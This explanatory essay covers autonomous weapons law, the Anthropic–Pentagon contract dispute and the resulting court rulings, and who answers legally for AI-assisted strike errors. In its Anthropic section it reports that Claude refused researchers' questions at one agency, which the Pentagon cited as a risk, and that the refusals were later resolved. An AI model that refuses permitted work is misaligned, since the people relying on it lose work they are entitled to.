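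Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the binding treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty.

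The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, the drone over the strait would presumably be restricted, because it targets aircraft, while a drone that targets soldiers would be illegal. Even a strong treaty wouldn't change anything for the officer with 90 seconds, because the talks don't cover software that only advises.

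### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A company can also limit military AI through its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, was already supplying the Pentagon's classified networks. Liang reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

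According to Bloomberg, Anthropic insisted that AI isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could eventually remove the objection about reliability, but not the one about who decides.

The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could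 manipulate the model after deployment.

The Pentagon has more reason to worry about unexpected refusals than about contract terms. A commander who knows about a restriction can plan around it or choose another supplier, which she can't do when a refusal surprises her in the middle of a battle. But a contract term allowing "any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon very little on autonomous weapons, because no US statute generally bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. If Congress passed the Senate's provisions on human judgment, the same term would allow less.

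The courts have split. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the Pentagon had misapplied the law and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore didn't require hostile intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

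By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports that the designation the court upheld remains in force, while the California court's injunction blocks the other designation. The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier and leave open whether a machine may attack without a person's approval.

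### An officer approves a wrong recommendation

Suppose an AI adviser labels a farm lorry as a missile launcher. A colonel has 90 seconds to decide and approves a rocket strike that kills the driver and two passengers.

The colonel is responsible for the attack because she ordered it. The law of war requires her to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and investigators would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. If the image on her screen plainly showed a lorry, she may have been reckless. If it was blurred and the software had a good record on such images, she probably made an honest mistake, which is not a war crime. Her superiors could still discipline her for carelessness that falls short of a crime.

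The doctrine of command responsibility might apply to her general. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts command responsibility as customary law.

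This doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the colonel made an honest mistake, she committed no crime that the general could be guilty of failing to prevent. He can still be held responsible for his own decisions, such as setting a 90-second limit when he knew that the adviser often confused lorries with launchers.

Those decisions may deserve more scrutiny than the colonel's. Suppose the general's headquarters approves 1,000 strike recommendations, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. Every approval might be reasonable on its own, yet the general can expect about 50 wrong strikes. He can't know which ones, but he can compare that number with how many his staff would get wrong without the software. He can also decide whether to allow more time for strikes near civilians.

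The developer may have contributed by training the classifier on too few pictures of farm vehicles. But victims have little chance of winning damages from a weapons maker in US courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, partly because it found that the makers owed no duty of care to people whom US forces attacked in combat. The Pentagon can punish a supplier by ending its contract, but the supplier may blame the Pentagon's data for the mistake, as Palantir did after Minab.

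A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether an officer or software made the mistake, and even if no individual has been found guilty. But it can be hard to get a state to accept that responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

### A drone attacks the wrong aircraft

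Suppose an F-22 pilot sees two aircraft ahead, an enemy fighter and a neutral country's patrol plane. He authorises his drone to attack the fighter. The two aircraft cross paths, and the drone's software mistakenly applies his authorisation to the patrol plane, which the drone destroys with a missile.

The pilot approved a different shot. It's hard to see what he did wrong unless he noticed the switch in time to stop the attack or skipped a check his training required. The Pentagon calls the result an "unintended engagement".

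Command responsibility is even harder to apply here than in the colonel's case, because a drone is not a subordinate in law and can't commit a crime that a commander should have prevented. The commander who sent the drone would answer for her own negligence if, for instance, testers had warned her that the software confused crossing aircraft and she didn't tell the pilots. Higher officials may not have signed any approval they could be held responsible for, because the drone, as a semi-autonomous weapon, would not have needed senior review.

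Different companies can supply a CCA's mission software and flight software, so more than one developer may be involved. If the mission software sent the correct target and another program changed it, whoever wrote that other program is at fault. If the government's common standard allowed two readings of the same message, both companies could have followed the standard correctly. In any of these cases, the neutral country would have a claim against the United States without having to prove which program failed.

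### Testing the responsibility gap

In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to fairly blame for an atrocity. He reasoned that the programmer couldn't have predicted what the weapon would do, the commander couldn't have controlled it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The usual reply is that commanders already answer for acts they delegate. A general who sends a company into a town can't predict or control every soldier, but he is responsible for their training, orders and supervision. US policy treats machines similarly. The directive requires appropriate care from everyone who authorises or operates a weapon, and under the targeting doctrine commanders remain responsible whatever tool they use.

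This reply works well for negligence. If a commander uses a drone where she knows it fails, we can blame her without deciding whether the drone is an agent. The reply works less well for crimes, because the law of command responsibility was built around a subordinate who is guilty of the crime. If a soldier murders a prisoner, he is guilty, and his commander may also be guilty for failing to stop him. When a machine does something that would be a crime if a soldier had chosen to do it, there is no guilty subordinate.

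The responsibility gap is still narrower than Sparrow's argument suggests, because it exists only if nobody was reckless or careless. The same gap can also arise without an autonomous weapon. The captain of the Vincennes personally decided to fire after his crew misread correct data. The US military disciplined none of them, the court rejected the lawsuit, and the government paid without admitting liability. Although a human made the decision, nobody answered for the 290 deaths in a way the families were likely to find adequate.

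AI could make such outcomes more common by dividing the fault among more people. An analyst fails to update a file, an engineer leaves out a warning, a general shortens the reviews and an officer trusts what the screen shows. Each may have made a small and understandable mistake.

Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to someone higher in the chain of command. Under strict liability, whoever authorises a system would answer for everything it does. Someone would then always be legally responsible, but commanders who took every reasonable precaution and were unlucky would be punished. Strict liability seems fairer for the state, which can pay compensation without anyone going to prison.

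Better records would do more to establish individual responsibility than a new theory of blame. The Senate's draft requirement to keep the data and logic behind target selection would help investigators find the person who was careless, if there was one. In the case of the patrol plane, they would need to know which aircraft the pilot selected and which one the drone was following before and after the two crossed. If the label changed only when they crossed, the pilot chose correctly, and investigators should ask who knew that the software could make that mistake.
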